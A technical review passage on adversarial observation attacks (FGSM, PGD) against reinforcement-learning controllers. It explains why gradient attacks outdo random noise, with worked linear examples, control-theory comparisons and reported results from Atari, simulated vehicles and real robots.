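Zhang and colleagues call the attack that maximises it the maximal action difference attack. Dividing by the variance makes a change of 0.1 count for more in a joint the controller normally moves precisely than in one it moves with a lot of random variation.

Mandlekar and colleagues maximised the squared size of the action, because large torques can make a robot unstable. Maximising this loss cannot produce attacks that work by making an action too small, such as one that stops a car from braking. Other attacks use a critic, a second network that estimates future reward.

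### Why action-difference losses need a random start

The squared difference and the KL divergence share a problem. The gradient of the squared difference is

$$\nabla L(\tilde o) = 2\,J(\tilde o)^{\top}\bigl(\pi(\tilde o) - \pi(o)\bigr)$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the actions with respect to the readings. At the true observation, $\tilde o = o$, the bracket is zero and so is the gradient. The loss can never be negative and equals zero at $o$, so the true observation is the bottom of a valley, where the ground is flat. The KL divergence has its minimum at the same point.

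FGSM started at the true observation therefore returns the readings unchanged. The controller scores the same under attack as it does undisturbed, so it looks perfectly robust. PGD fails in the same way if it starts at the true observation, because every step multiplies the step size by the sign of zero.

A small random perturbation before the first gradient step solves the problem. Suppose a controller outputs one continuous action, $a = w\cdot x$, with the same $w$ and $x$ as before, so the undisturbed action is 0.55. A random start of (0.01, 0.02, −0.01, 0.01) changes the action by −0.045. The gradient is now $2 \times (-0.045) \times w$, or (−0.18, 0.09, −0.135, 0.27). Moving each input in the direction of its gradient's sign until it is 0.08 from its original value, the full budget, lowers the action to −0.05.

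A different random start might have raised the action slightly. The gradient would then have pointed the other way, and the attack would have pushed the action up to 1.15. Both results change the action by 0.60 and have the same loss, but on a real machine one might be harmless and the other might cause a crash.

Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the gradient at every step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The gradient is zero at the first step, so the noise alone determines the direction. They report that the noise is enough to escape that point and that ten steps sufficed when they used the method in training.

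Small details of the loss formula can determine whether the gradient vanishes. Using the controller's original action probabilities as the target gives the loss $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid o)\log\pi(a\mid\tilde o)$, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant and so has zero gradient at $o$. Huang and colleagues' version puts all the target weight on the preferred action, which avoids the problem unless the controller is already certain. Wang's version, which swaps the two distributions, generally avoids it too. A tester can detect this failure in any attack by checking whether the perturbations it applies are all zero.

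### The 2017 Atari experiments

Huang and colleagues' study set the pattern for later tests, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it used only FGSM and older training algorithms. It was the first to attack networks at run time, after their training was complete. Behzadan and Munir had published an attack on DQNs a few weeks earlier, and Schott and colleagues credit them with first showing that such networks are vulnerable, but Mandlekar and colleagues note that this earlier attack prevented a network from learning properly.

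The four games were Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game, the researchers trained five controllers with each of three algorithms: DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). They kept up to three of the best from each five and averaged the score over ten episodes. The input was the last four screen images in greyscale, each 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1.

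An ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, often cut the score by half or more. Controllers trained with all three algorithms were vulnerable, but DQN controllers were the most affected, especially under ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The study also compared norms. For the same ε, the ℓ1 attack did the most damage, by changing a few pixels a lot. In one Pong example, the best ℓ1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one, and the controller missed the real ball.

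Part of the ℓ1 attack's advantage comes from how the researchers matched the budgets. They scaled the ℓ2 budget by $\sqrt d$ and gave the ℓ1 attack a budget of $\varepsilon d$, the ℓ1 length of a perturbation that moves all $d$ inputs by ε. Any perturbation that fits the ℓ∞ budget also fits the other two, so the best ℓ1 attack is never weaker than the best ℓ∞ attack. In the four-number example, the matched budgets change the margin by 7.5ε for ℓ∞, 8.1ε for ℓ2 and 12ε for ℓ1. In the Atari games at ε = 0.001, the ℓ1 budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. A person could notice that, but the ℓ∞ change is invisible.

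The ℓ1 attack lost the least effectiveness in the transfer tests. For most games and algorithms, it was nearly as harmful when the substitute was trained with a different algorithm as when the attacker had the target's own weights.

### PGD step by step

PGD searches inside the budget box. The common ℓ∞ version works as follows:

1. **Start.** Set $\delta^0$ to zero, or draw each of its entries at random between −ε and ε.
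2. **Gradient.** Compute $g = \nabla L(o + \delta^k)$, the gradient at the current perturbed observation.
3. **Step.** Add $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ to the perturbation, where α is the step size.
4. **Projection.** Set any entry above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε.
5. **Clipping.** If $o + \delta$ contains an impossible reading, move it to the nearest valid value.
6. **Repetition.** Do steps 2 to 5 a total of $K$ times.
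7. **Restarts.** Optionally, repeat everything from several random starts and keep the perturbation with the highest loss.

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the step, the projection and the clipping in one formula:

$$x^*_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon,X}\bigl\{x^*_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^*_k))\bigr\}$$

Here $X$ is the set of valid readings. PGD is the same as FGSM when it takes one step with α = ε and starts at zero. PGD increases the loss, although its name refers to gradient descent because optimisation methods are conventionally written as minimisation.

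Clipping can weaken the attack considerably. The maps in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* contain only zeros and ones, so clipping cancels the change wherever the gradient step would raise a one or lower a zero, and that part of the budget goes unused.

A small example shows what the extra steps can achieve. Suppose that an attacker may change one reading by up to ε = 0.1, and that the controller's margin for its preferred action depends on the change $\delta$ as

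$$m(\delta) = 0.5 - 10\delta + 30\max(0,\ \delta - 0.065)$$

The margin falls until $\delta$ reaches 0.065 and then rises again. The ReLU, a common network unit, produces this kind of bend. The slope at zero is negative, so FGSM moves the reading by the full 0.1. The margin there is 0.55, higher than before the attack, and the action doesn't change. PGD with steps of 0.01 reaches 0.07, where the slope has reversed, and then alternates between 0.06 and 0.07. The margin is negative at both points, so the attack succeeds.

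With larger steps, PGD can end on a perturbation that fails. With steps of 0.02, it passes through 0.06, where the margin is −0.10, and then alternates between 0.08 and 0.06. After ten steps it is at 0.08, where the margin is 0.15, so the attack fails even though it found a successful perturbation earlier. Keeping the perturbation with the highest loss avoids this, but Jin and colleagues, for instance, apply the last one.

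Restarts help when the loss has several peaks, and a controller test can use them in two ways. The tester can compare the restarts at each control step and apply the perturbation with the highest loss, which strengthens the attack at every step. Or the tester can run all the episodes once per restart and report the lowest score. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* used the second method with five starts, and success was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with a single start. Some of that drop may be chance, because the lowest of five noisy averages tends to be below a single one even if the attacks are equally strong.

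Papers also use the name PGD for different procedures. Jin and colleagues' formula adds the raw gradient instead of its sign. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), a method for training controllers with provable robustness, tests them with a version that rescales the gradient. In one experiment, *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* uses the label PGD* for a random search with no gradients at all. The search draws 32 perturbations from the box, estimates the value of the action that each would cause, and picks from those. The task, balancing a pole on a cart, has four readings, as in the linear example. In that example, the best of 32 random draws would typically lower the margin by about 4.8ε, compared with 7.5ε for FGSM. The paper clearly states that PGD* is a random search, but a reader who looks only at the chart labels could mistake it for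 a stronger attack.

### Step size and reach

PGD can move any one reading by at most $K\alpha$, which happens when every step goes in the same direction. If $K\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, PGD cannot use the whole budget.

A common choice is $K = 10$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon/10$, which gives a reach of exactly ε. It is the default in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, and *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* uses it too. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule, α = ε/K, for DQN. If the attack starts at the true observation, a reading reaches the edge of the box only if all ten steps have the same sign. One step in the other direction leaves it at 0.8ε, and two leave it at 0.6ε. This weakens the attack if the gradient flipped only briefly and the best perturbation lies at the edge, but not if it flipped because the best perturbation lies inside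 the box, as in the example with the bend.

A random start makes the shortfall worse. A reading that starts at −0.5ε must travel 1.5ε to reach +ε, but ten steps of ε/10 cover at most ε. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* uses $\alpha = 2\varepsilon/10$ with ten steps, so a reading can cross the whole box from any starting point. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of attacks on classifiers, uses 20 steps of 0.25ε, which can cover 5ε.

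The table shows the results of these settings for a linear controller, where the gradient's signs never change. It also includes an illustrative intermediate setting of 25 steps of 0.05ε.

| Steps $K$ | Step size α | Reach $K\alpha$ | Chance that a reading gets to the best edge from a random start | Average final change in the best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1ε | 1ε | 50% | 0.75ε |
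| 25 | 0.05ε | 1.25ε | 63% | 0.86ε |
| 10 | 0.2ε | 2ε | 100% | 1.00ε |
| 20 | 0.25ε | 5ε | 100% | 1.00ε |

With the settings in the first row, PGD from a random start lowers the margin in the four-number example by 5.6ε on average, while FGSM lowers it by 7.5ε. The random start is optional in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, and turning it on without increasing the step size may weaken the attack. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), ten-step PGD against cybersecurity classifiers was also weaker than FGSM at small step sizes, but it was stronger at large ones.

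*CAMP in the Odyssey* fixes the step size and computes the number of steps instead, so the reach is always about twice the budget available at that moment. In its tests, the attacker has to spread a limited budget over a whole episode. The paper removes the random start from one PGD-like attack because it used up that budget too quickly.

Reach is an upper limit, and the actual distance depends on how well the steps agree. Ignoring projection, the squared length of the total perturbation after steps $u_1, \dots, u_K$ is

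$$\Bigl\|\sum_k u_k\Bigr\|_2^2 = \sum_k \|u_k\|_2^2 + 2\sum_{j<k} u_j\cdot u_k$$

If all $K$ steps point in the same direction, the total displacement is $K$ times the length of one step. If their directions are unrelated, the second sum averages to zero and the total displacement is typically only $\sqrt K$ times the length of one step. Ten unrelated steps of ε/10 would therefore cover about a third of the distance that ten steps in the same direction do.

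*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports that PGD made less progress against networks trained by reinforcement learning than against networks trained by supervised learning, because its steps were unstable or opposed each other. Against the supervised networks, the steps kept to stable directions. Low damage from a short PGD run on a learned controller could therefore mean that the steps partly cancelled each other out, and that a longer or better-aimed search would find a harmful perturbation.

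Adding steps eventually stops making the attack stronger. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets tested. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of steps from 10 to 50 against their most robust Atari controllers and saw no further drop in reward.

### What each attack models, and the time it takes

FGSM models an attacker who can compute only one gradient per control step and must rely on a linear approximation of the loss. PGD models an attacker with the same information but more time, who can account for curvature in the loss by recomputing the gradient as the perturbation changes. PGD still uses only first-order information, the gradients at the points it visits.

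The extra search can make a large difference. In Mohan and colleagues' benchmark, a version of the lander with continuous engine controls kept 97% of its undisturbed score under FGSM, averaged over the budgets, but only 59% under PGD. Neither attack can prove that a controller is safe, because even PGD finds only one high-loss perturbation, and a worse one may exist elsewhere in the box.

Many robots choose actions 50 times a second, which leaves 20 milliseconds per control step. The table shows how long each gradient computation could take if the attacker could use all 20 milliseconds.

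| Attack | Gradient computations per control step | Time for each at 50 steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 20 ms |
| PGD, 10 steps, one start | 10 | 2 ms |
| PGD, 20 steps, three starts | 60 | 0.33 ms |

Each gradient computation takes a forward and a backward pass. An attack with a random start usually needs one more forward pass, on the true observation, to find the action it pushes the controller away from. The controller also needs its own forward pass.

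For small networks, the arithmetic is fast enough. A lander controller with two hidden layers of 64 units needs about 4,900 multiplications per forward pass, so a modern processor can do the arithmetic for 60 forward and backward passes in far less than 20 milliseconds. Software overhead may take longer than the arithmetic.

Jin and colleagues measured how long PGD took to attack three large camera-based controllers on a real surgical robot. The robot's practice tasks were removing foam fragments and stitching artificial tissue.

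| Controller | PGD time per observation | Equivalent number of 20 ms control steps |
|---|---|---|
| Action Chunking Transformer (ACT) | 84–111 ms | 4–6 |
| π0, a vision-language-action model | 3.1–3.3 s | 153–167 |
| Diffusion Policy | 4.6–5.3 s | 232–267 |

When the aim was only to disrupt the task, PGD reduced the success rates of all three controllers from between 50% and 90% to zero on both tasks, with ten trials per result. The delay may have contributed to the failures, because the controllers were also receiving late images. The random-noise comparison had no such delay, since it took only 0.1 milliseconds per image.

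The delay also made the attack easier to notice. Nine students watched recordings of attacked trials and pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. They took an average of 1.8 seconds with PGD, compared with 5.2 and 6.3 seconds for two faster attacks. Jin and colleagues attribute the difference to a visible slowdown in the video.

The two faster attacks did most of their computing in advance. One took 0.1 milliseconds to apply the same precomputed perturbation to each image, but it was less effective than PGD in most tests. The other used a trained network to generate a new perturbation for each image in 4 to 20 milliseconds. It also reduced success to zero in all disruption tests, but its results are not directly comparable with PGD's because it had no fixed budget and often changed the images more visibly.

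The time an attack takes to compute doesn't affect most published tests because they run in simulation, which pauses until the attack is ready. A 60-gradient PGD test against a large controller therefore measures how much harm a perturbation within the budget can do, even if no attacker could compute it quickly enough on the real machine.

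## Why a gradient attack does more harm than noise of the same size

A gradient attack can do much more harm than random noise that moves every reading by the same amount, because its changes all push the action in the same direction. Random changes push the action both ways and largely cancel, first across the readings at one time step and then across successive steps. In a linear controller, each kind of cancellation has a simple formula, and the two effects multiply.

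### Cancellation across readings

Take the controller that picks action A when the weighted sum $m = w \cdot x$ is positive. Suppose a coin toss for each reading decides whether it moves up or down by ε. Every reading then moves exactly as far as it would under FGSM, so the two perturbations have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm. With $s_i = \pm 1$ for the result of each toss, the margin changes by

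$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i s_i w_i$$

The average of this sum is zero. When it is squared, each cross term $s_i s_j w_i w_j$ also averages to zero because the tosses are independent, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(w\cdot\delta)^2\bigr] = \varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2 = \varepsilon^2\|w\|_2^2$$

Noise therefore typically changes the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, while FGSM changes it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ is 1 if the controller uses only one reading and reaches its maximum, $\sqrt d$, if all $d$ weights have the same absolute value.

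In the four-number example, $\|w\|_1 = 7.5$ and $\|w\|_2 = 4.03$, so the ratio is 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. The margin is 0.55. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 changes the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the action flips when that change is more than 1.7 standard deviations in the wrong direction. The table compares this noise with other perturbations of the same nominal size at the same observation.

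| Perturbation | How often the action flips |
|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.08 | Always |
| Random signs, ±0.08 | 6% of draws |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.08 | 4% of draws |
| Uniform noise between −0.08 and 0.08 | 0.004% of draws |

Noise with random signs succeeds only when all four signs match the attack's, which happens in 1 draw out of 16. Uniform noise within the same budget as FGSM must land in one small corner of the box, which happens about once in 23,000 draws.

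The gap widens quickly as readings are added. The next table is for equal weights and an action that FGSM could flip with a budget of ε/2. The last column gives the chance that Gaussian noise with σ = ε flips the same action.

| Readings | Example | Ratio $\sqrt d$ | Chance of a flip from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Lunar lander | 2.8 | 8% |
| 75 | Path-finding map | 8.7 | 0.0007% |
| 376 | A common simulated humanoid | 19 | About 2 × 10⁻²² |
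| 1,764 | A 42-by-42-pixel game image | 42 | Below 10⁻⁹⁷ |

Real controllers rarely weight all their readings equally, so $\sqrt d$ is an upper limit for this comparison. An attacker also doesn't need to control every reading. With equal weights, controlling $\sqrt d$ of them changes the margin as much as random signs on all $d$ typically do. For the game image, this is 42 of the 1,764 pixels.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a version of this result for the ℓ2 norm that also covers nonlinear classifiers. A random direction has a component of only about $1/\sqrt d$ along the shortest path to the decision boundary, so a random perturbation typically has to be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the classifier's output. For a linear classifier, this holds with high probability, up to constant factors, whatever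 the weights.

For a nonlinear classifier, the theorem requires a nearly flat boundary. Fawzi and colleagues define the curvature κ as one divided by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where the fit is tightest. For a random direction, the condition is

$$\kappa\, r^* \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta\, d}$$

where ζ is at least 1 and grows with the confidence required. The $d$ appears because a random perturbation travels a long way sideways. Over a distance $L$, a curved boundary departs from a flat one by about $\kappa L^2/2$. With $L = \sqrt d\, r^*$, that is $\kappa d (r^*)^2/2$, which is small compared with $r^*$ only if $\kappa r^*$ is well below $2/d$. For 75 readings, the theorem needs a radius of curvature at least 375 times the distance to the boundary.

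If an attacker can search only among $m$ randomly chosen directions, the theorem's factor falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$, so an attacker with 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times the shortest one. Fawzi and colleagues tested this on four image networks, using between 1% and 100% of the directions, and the average measured lengths were within 10% of the predicted ones. In two-dimensional slices through three of the networks, they found nearly straight boundaries except where the regions of several classes met, but they did not measure the curvature directly.

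### Cancellation over time

A controller acts repeatedly, and the machine carries the effect of each error into the next step. Suppose $x$ is a machine's deviation from its target, such as its tilt from upright, and the controller pushes back in proportion to the reading:

$$x_{t+1} = \lambda x_t + b\,a_t, \qquad a_t = -k(x_t + \delta_t)$$

Here λ describes how the deviation develops without control, $b$ is the strength of the actuator and $k$ is the controller's gain. Combining the two equations gives

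$$x_{t+1} = \rho x_t - bk\,\delta_t, \qquad \rho = \lambda - bk$$

The number ρ is the fraction of a deviation that remains one step later. We assume it lies between 0 and 1, so the machine returns smoothly to its target.

With white noise of standard deviation σ, the new error is independent of the current deviation, so their variances add. In the long run the variance $V$ stops changing, which means that $V = \rho^2 V + b^2k^2\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of $x$ is therefore

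$$\frac{bk\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

An attacker with a budget of ε does best by applying the same error at every step. The errors from earlier steps have shrunk by factors of ρ, ρ² and so on, but they all have the same sign, so the deviation grows towards

$$bk\varepsilon\,(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots) = \frac{bk\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

For σ = ε, the ratio of the second result to the first is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

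This ratio is 1.7 for ρ = 0.5, 4.4 for ρ = 0.9 and 14 for ρ = 0.99. When a loop corrects slowly, past errors persist longer, so random errors have more chances to cancel and steady ones have more time to add up. At ρ = 0.9, a steady error reaches 90% of its full effect in 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds at 50 steps a second.

This comparison uses a typical deviation under noise but the largest one under attack. If a single large deviation is enough to cause a crash, the largest deviation in a noisy episode matters more than a typical one, and it may be two or three standard deviations. Using that value instead narrows the gap at ρ = 0.9 to roughly a factor of two.

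If the machine stays where it is without control (λ = 1), then $bk = 1-\rho$ and the steady error moves it by ε, to the place where the false reading is zero. An unstable machine moves further. With λ = 1.1 and ρ = 0.9, $bk$ is 0.2 and the offset is 2ε. If ρ is negative, the machine overshoots its target at every step, and the most harmful error alternates in sign instead of staying constant.

In a controller with several readings, the two ratios multiply. With eight equally weighted readings and ρ = 0.9, a perfectly aligned and steady attack causes a deviation 12 times the typical deviation under random-sign noise of the same size. FGSM gains the factor of 2.8 at every step, but it gains the factor of 4.4 only if it keeps pushing in the same direction from step to step. If an action-difference attack's random start sets a new direction at each step, the errors cancel over time as noise does,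 leaving only the factor of 2.8.

### Average-case and worst-case control

Control engineers have long used separate methods for random and worst-case disturbances. Linear-quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control minimises the expected value of a quadratic penalty, such as squared deviation plus squared effort, under random disturbances. H∞ control ("H-infinity") limits the damage from the worst disturbance of a given total energy.

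Each approach measures the strength of a system's response differently. In *Interpretations for Standard Optimization Setup*, Megretski (2004) shows that the square of the H2 norm, which LQG control minimises, is the long-run variance of the response to white noise. The H∞ norm is the largest factor by which the system can amplify the square root of a signal's energy. For the loop above, the H2 norm is $bk/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ and the H∞ norm is $bk/(1-\rho)$, the same expressions as before. An attack budget, however, limits the error at each step rather than the total energy, and the design method for that kind of limit is called L1 control. In this simple loop the worst-case factors for the two kinds of limit are equal, but in more complicated loops a per-step limit can allow larger deviations than the H∞ norm suggests.

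Reducing a controller's deviation under noise may not reduce its deviation under attack. With λ = 1, lowering the gain so that ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the noise-induced deviation from 0.58σ to 0.23σ, because the loop averages over more readings. The offset from a steady attack stays at ε, so a noise test would show a 60% improvement even though the controller is just as exposed to the attack.

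Protecting a controller against the worst case can also worsen its ordinary performance. In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022), Lee, Zhang and colleagues note that H∞ controllers often perform much worse than others under random disturbances. They derive controllers for a mixture of random and worst-case disturbances, which lets an engineer choose how much ordinary performance to give up. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) takes the same approach to controllers that work from measurements instead of the full state. A network trained to maximise its average return in a noisy simulator is closer to the LQG case, so there is little reason to expect it to resist a steady, aligned error.

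### An early comparison on Pong

*Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) made one of the first direct comparisons of noise and FGSM on a learned controller. The study covers only one game, Pong, and one training algorithm, A3C, so it is now mainly of historical interest. The controller played from 42 by 42 pixel greyscale images, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise of up to 0.02 made little difference, while noise of 0.05 or more severely reduced the score. FGSM was effective at 0.001 and 0.005, so the harmful noise was 10 to 50 times larger. The linear estimate of this ratio for 1,764 equally weighted inputs is 42, but the study tested too few levels for a close comparison.

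Kos and Song also used unusual noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and β, so it could only brighten pixels. At β = 0.05, it raised the average brightness by 0.025, while its random part had a standard deviation of 0.014. The brightening was the same in every frame, so it didn't average out, and it may have caused much of the damage. Zero-mean noise might have needed a higher level to do as much harm, which would widen the gap between noise and the gradient attack.

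Two other tests on Pong fit the argument about time. Applying an FGSM perturbation of 0.001 to every tenth frame had little effect. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between was as effective as computing one for every frame. In the one-dimensional loop with ρ = 0.9, an error applied at every tenth step produces a peak deviation only 15% as large as a steady error. Pong is not a linear loop, but the reused perturbation kept working as the image changed.

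An attacker can also choose when to act. Kos and Song applied perturbations only when the controller's estimate of future reward was high, which in Pong tends to be just before it scores. Perturbing about 120 frames per episode this way did much more harm than perturbing 125 evenly spaced frames.

In their plots of the chosen action around one frame, the regions for different actions were fragmented, even after the researchers merged actions with identical effects. The theorem on flat boundaries may therefore not apply to controllers. Some of the fragmentation may be an artefact, because A3C chooses actions at random from its probabilities and each point shows the most common of seven draws. If the boundaries really are that irregular, noise could do more harm than the $\sqrt d$ rule predicts.

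### Safe controllers in simulation and on a robot

Fan and colleagues provide more recent evidence using controllers trained to earn reward while obeying safety limits. In four of their five tasks, a simulated car or drone either circles without crossing a boundary or runs down a corridor below a speed limit. The fifth is a driving simulation with a speed limit of 10 km/h. The safety cost is the number of steps in which the vehicle breaks a limit.

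The attack is built from recordings of safe behaviour and uses three networks. The first learns to tell the states in those recordings from the states that a learner reaches, and its output serves as a danger score. The second is the learner, which stands in for the target controller. The third predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. At each control step, the attacker runs 25 PGD steps of size 0.05ε to search for a perturbation that makes the stand-in choose an action with a dangerous predicted outcome, then uses that perturbation against the real controller.

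One experiment used the target's own gradients instead of the stand-in's, which gives the cleanest comparison between noise and a gradient attack. The table shows the average safety cost over 20 episodes at ε = 0.10, out of a maximum of 300. The scrambled score comes from networks trained on shuffled labels, so it contains no information about danger.

| Perturbation | Car, circle | Car, corridor | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
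|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 39.1 | 34.0 | 11.7 | 128.8 |
| Gradient attack on a scrambled score | 52.8 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 83.9 |
| Gradient attack on the danger score | 100.7 | 70.2 | 68.8 | 267.1 |

The attack on the danger score did two to six times as much harm as uniform noise. Some of that gap comes from size, because a uniform draw between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε per reading. But the scrambled attack, which used the same gradient procedure and budget, did only slightly more harm than noise in three tasks and less in the fourth. Most of the extra damage therefore came from aiming at something related to safety.

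Noise did considerable harm here, and an attack computed on a substitute model did not always do more. In the full study, the transferred attack did less harm than random perturbations in three cases, one in the car's corridor task and two in the drone's. For the drone at ε = 0.10, the transferred attack caused a cost of 65.6, about half the figure for uniform noise in the table. Fan and colleagues later repeated the attack on other controllers they had trained independently for the same four car and drone tasks. With recordings of the target itself, the attack beat random perturbations in only 19 of 33 cases, although using recordings of a different controller raised that to 25. An attacker needs accurate gradients to get the $\sqrt d$ advantage, and can lose all of it by using a poor substitute model.

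Measuring only average return would have missed much of the damage. In the driving simulation, the return under attack stayed between 247 and 256, compared with 257 without an attack, while the safety cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 at the largest budget. The drone in the corridor even earned more reward as the budget and the number of violations increased.

Fan and colleagues also tested the attack on a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its controller received 128 features that another network extracted from the camera image, plus the robot's speed and rate of turn. The attack changed these inputs directly, as an intruder in the robot's software might, and did not alter the scene in front of the camera. Each run lasted up to 300 steps.

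| Perturbation of the robot's observations | Budget | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 of 20 |
| Uniform noise | 0.1 | 0 of 5 |
| Attack through the stand-in | 0.1 | 17 of 19 |
| Attack through the controller's own gradients | 0.1 | 5 of 5 |
| Attack through the controller's own gradients | 0.2 | 9 of 9 |
| Random perturbations, two kinds | 0.2 | 0 of 9 |

Under the stand-in attack, the median run lasted 93 steps. None of the five noisy runs left the track, but so few runs are compatible with a true exit rate as high as 45%. Still, if the attack and the noise had equal exit rates, a split as extreme as 17 of 19 attacked runs against 0 of 5 noisy runs would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 times. The researchers did not alternate attacked and undisturbed runs, so changes in the robot or the room could have contributed. However, every session ended with an undisturbed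 run, and none of those left the track.

The tests at 0.2 are more informative about the cause. One kind of random perturbation matched the attack's ℓ∞ budget, and the other matched both its ℓ∞ budget and its ℓ2 energy. Neither made the robot break its speed and turning limits noticeably more often than usual. Because these perturbations were the same size as the attack, the attack's larger effect must have come from its direction and timing.

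### What training on noise protects against

If noise and attacks do harm in different ways, training on noise may not protect a controller from an attack. Fan and colleagues tested this on six hardened controllers per task that other researchers had released. One had trained on uniform noise, and two on attacks that targeted either the controller's reward or its safety cost. The other three used Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial regularisation, which during training penalises large changes in a network's action probabilities when its observation changes slightly. The table gives the average safety cost over 50 episodes under the transferred attack at ε = 0.10.

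| Training | Car, circle | Drone, circle | Drone, corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Uniform noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Attacks aimed at reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Attacks aimed at safety cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Regularisation, standard version | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Regularisation, safety-cost version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularisation, reward version | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

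In the car's circling task, training on noise or attacks cut the cost under random perturbations from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but cut the cost under the transferred attack only from 97 to between 65 and 72. Testing these controllers with noise alone would have made them look well protected.

The high figures in the drone's corridor task may not mean that the training made the controllers more vulnerable, because the transferred attack was unusually weak against the undefended one. When the attack used the undefended controller's own gradients, it caused a cost of 267, slightly more than the 259 for the noise-trained controller. The stand-in may have matched the hardened controllers better than the undefended one. Each entry also comes from a single trained network, so differences between training runs could account for some of the variation.

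Regularisation reduced the safety cost in every case that Fan and colleagues included. The best version reduced it more than a hundredfold for the circling car, and the cost was still only 7.5 when the attacker used the controller's own gradients. Regularisation also lowered performance without an attack. In the drone's corridor task, the undisturbed return fell from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded the reward version because its return was close to zero. A drone that flies slowly is also less likely to break a speed limit, so caution may explain part of the protection. In a separate test in the car's corridor task, controllers that drove more slowly had a larger margin and no safety cost at budgets up to 0.10, even under an attack with their own gradients.

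Adding noise or random behaviour to the attacker's recordings was less reliable. It usually weakened the attack on the circling drone, but in the drone's corridor task the effect ranged from an attack six times weaker to one 25 times stronger.

The result was more encouraging in the Pong study, where the controller resisted some FGSM attacks after retraining on noise with β of 0.05 or 0.1. Kos and Song thought that retraining on FGSM itself might work better, however. The noise was far larger than the attacks, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.01. This difference matters because of how failures under noise relate to the distance to the nearest error.

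### Whether noise failures and attacks share a cause

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that noise failures and successful attacks are two signs of the same weakness. Suppose a linear classifier makes an error on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an input, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The ℓ2 distance from the clean input to the nearest error is then

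$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. In the four-number example, noise with σ = 0.08 flips the action in 4.4% of draws, which is 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. The formula gives a distance of 0.136, exactly the ℓ2 budget that the attack needed in the previous section.

At a fixed σ and error rate, the total size of the noise grows with the number of readings, but the distance given by the formula does not change. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean input. In an image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. On this view, an image classifier that makes even a few mistakes in heavy noise must have errors very close to its clean inputs, so it is unsurprising that attacks find them.

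Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors that PGD could find in several image networks, and most were at about the predicted distance. They also report that training on attacks improved accuracy in noise, and that training on noise gave some protection against attacks. The exception was a classifier of handwritten digits, which training on attacks had made more resistant to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise. They attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat.

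Later work disputes how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) accepts that sensitivity to noise would account for vulnerability to attacks, but points out that this leaves the sensitivity unexplained. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained image networks in a way that discouraged individual units from responding mainly to one class. In one network, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, while resistance to FGSM and PGD fell. The corruptions included blur and weather effects as well as noise, so the result doesn't contradict the formula for Gaussian noise, but it shows that better average performance can come with worse performance under attack.

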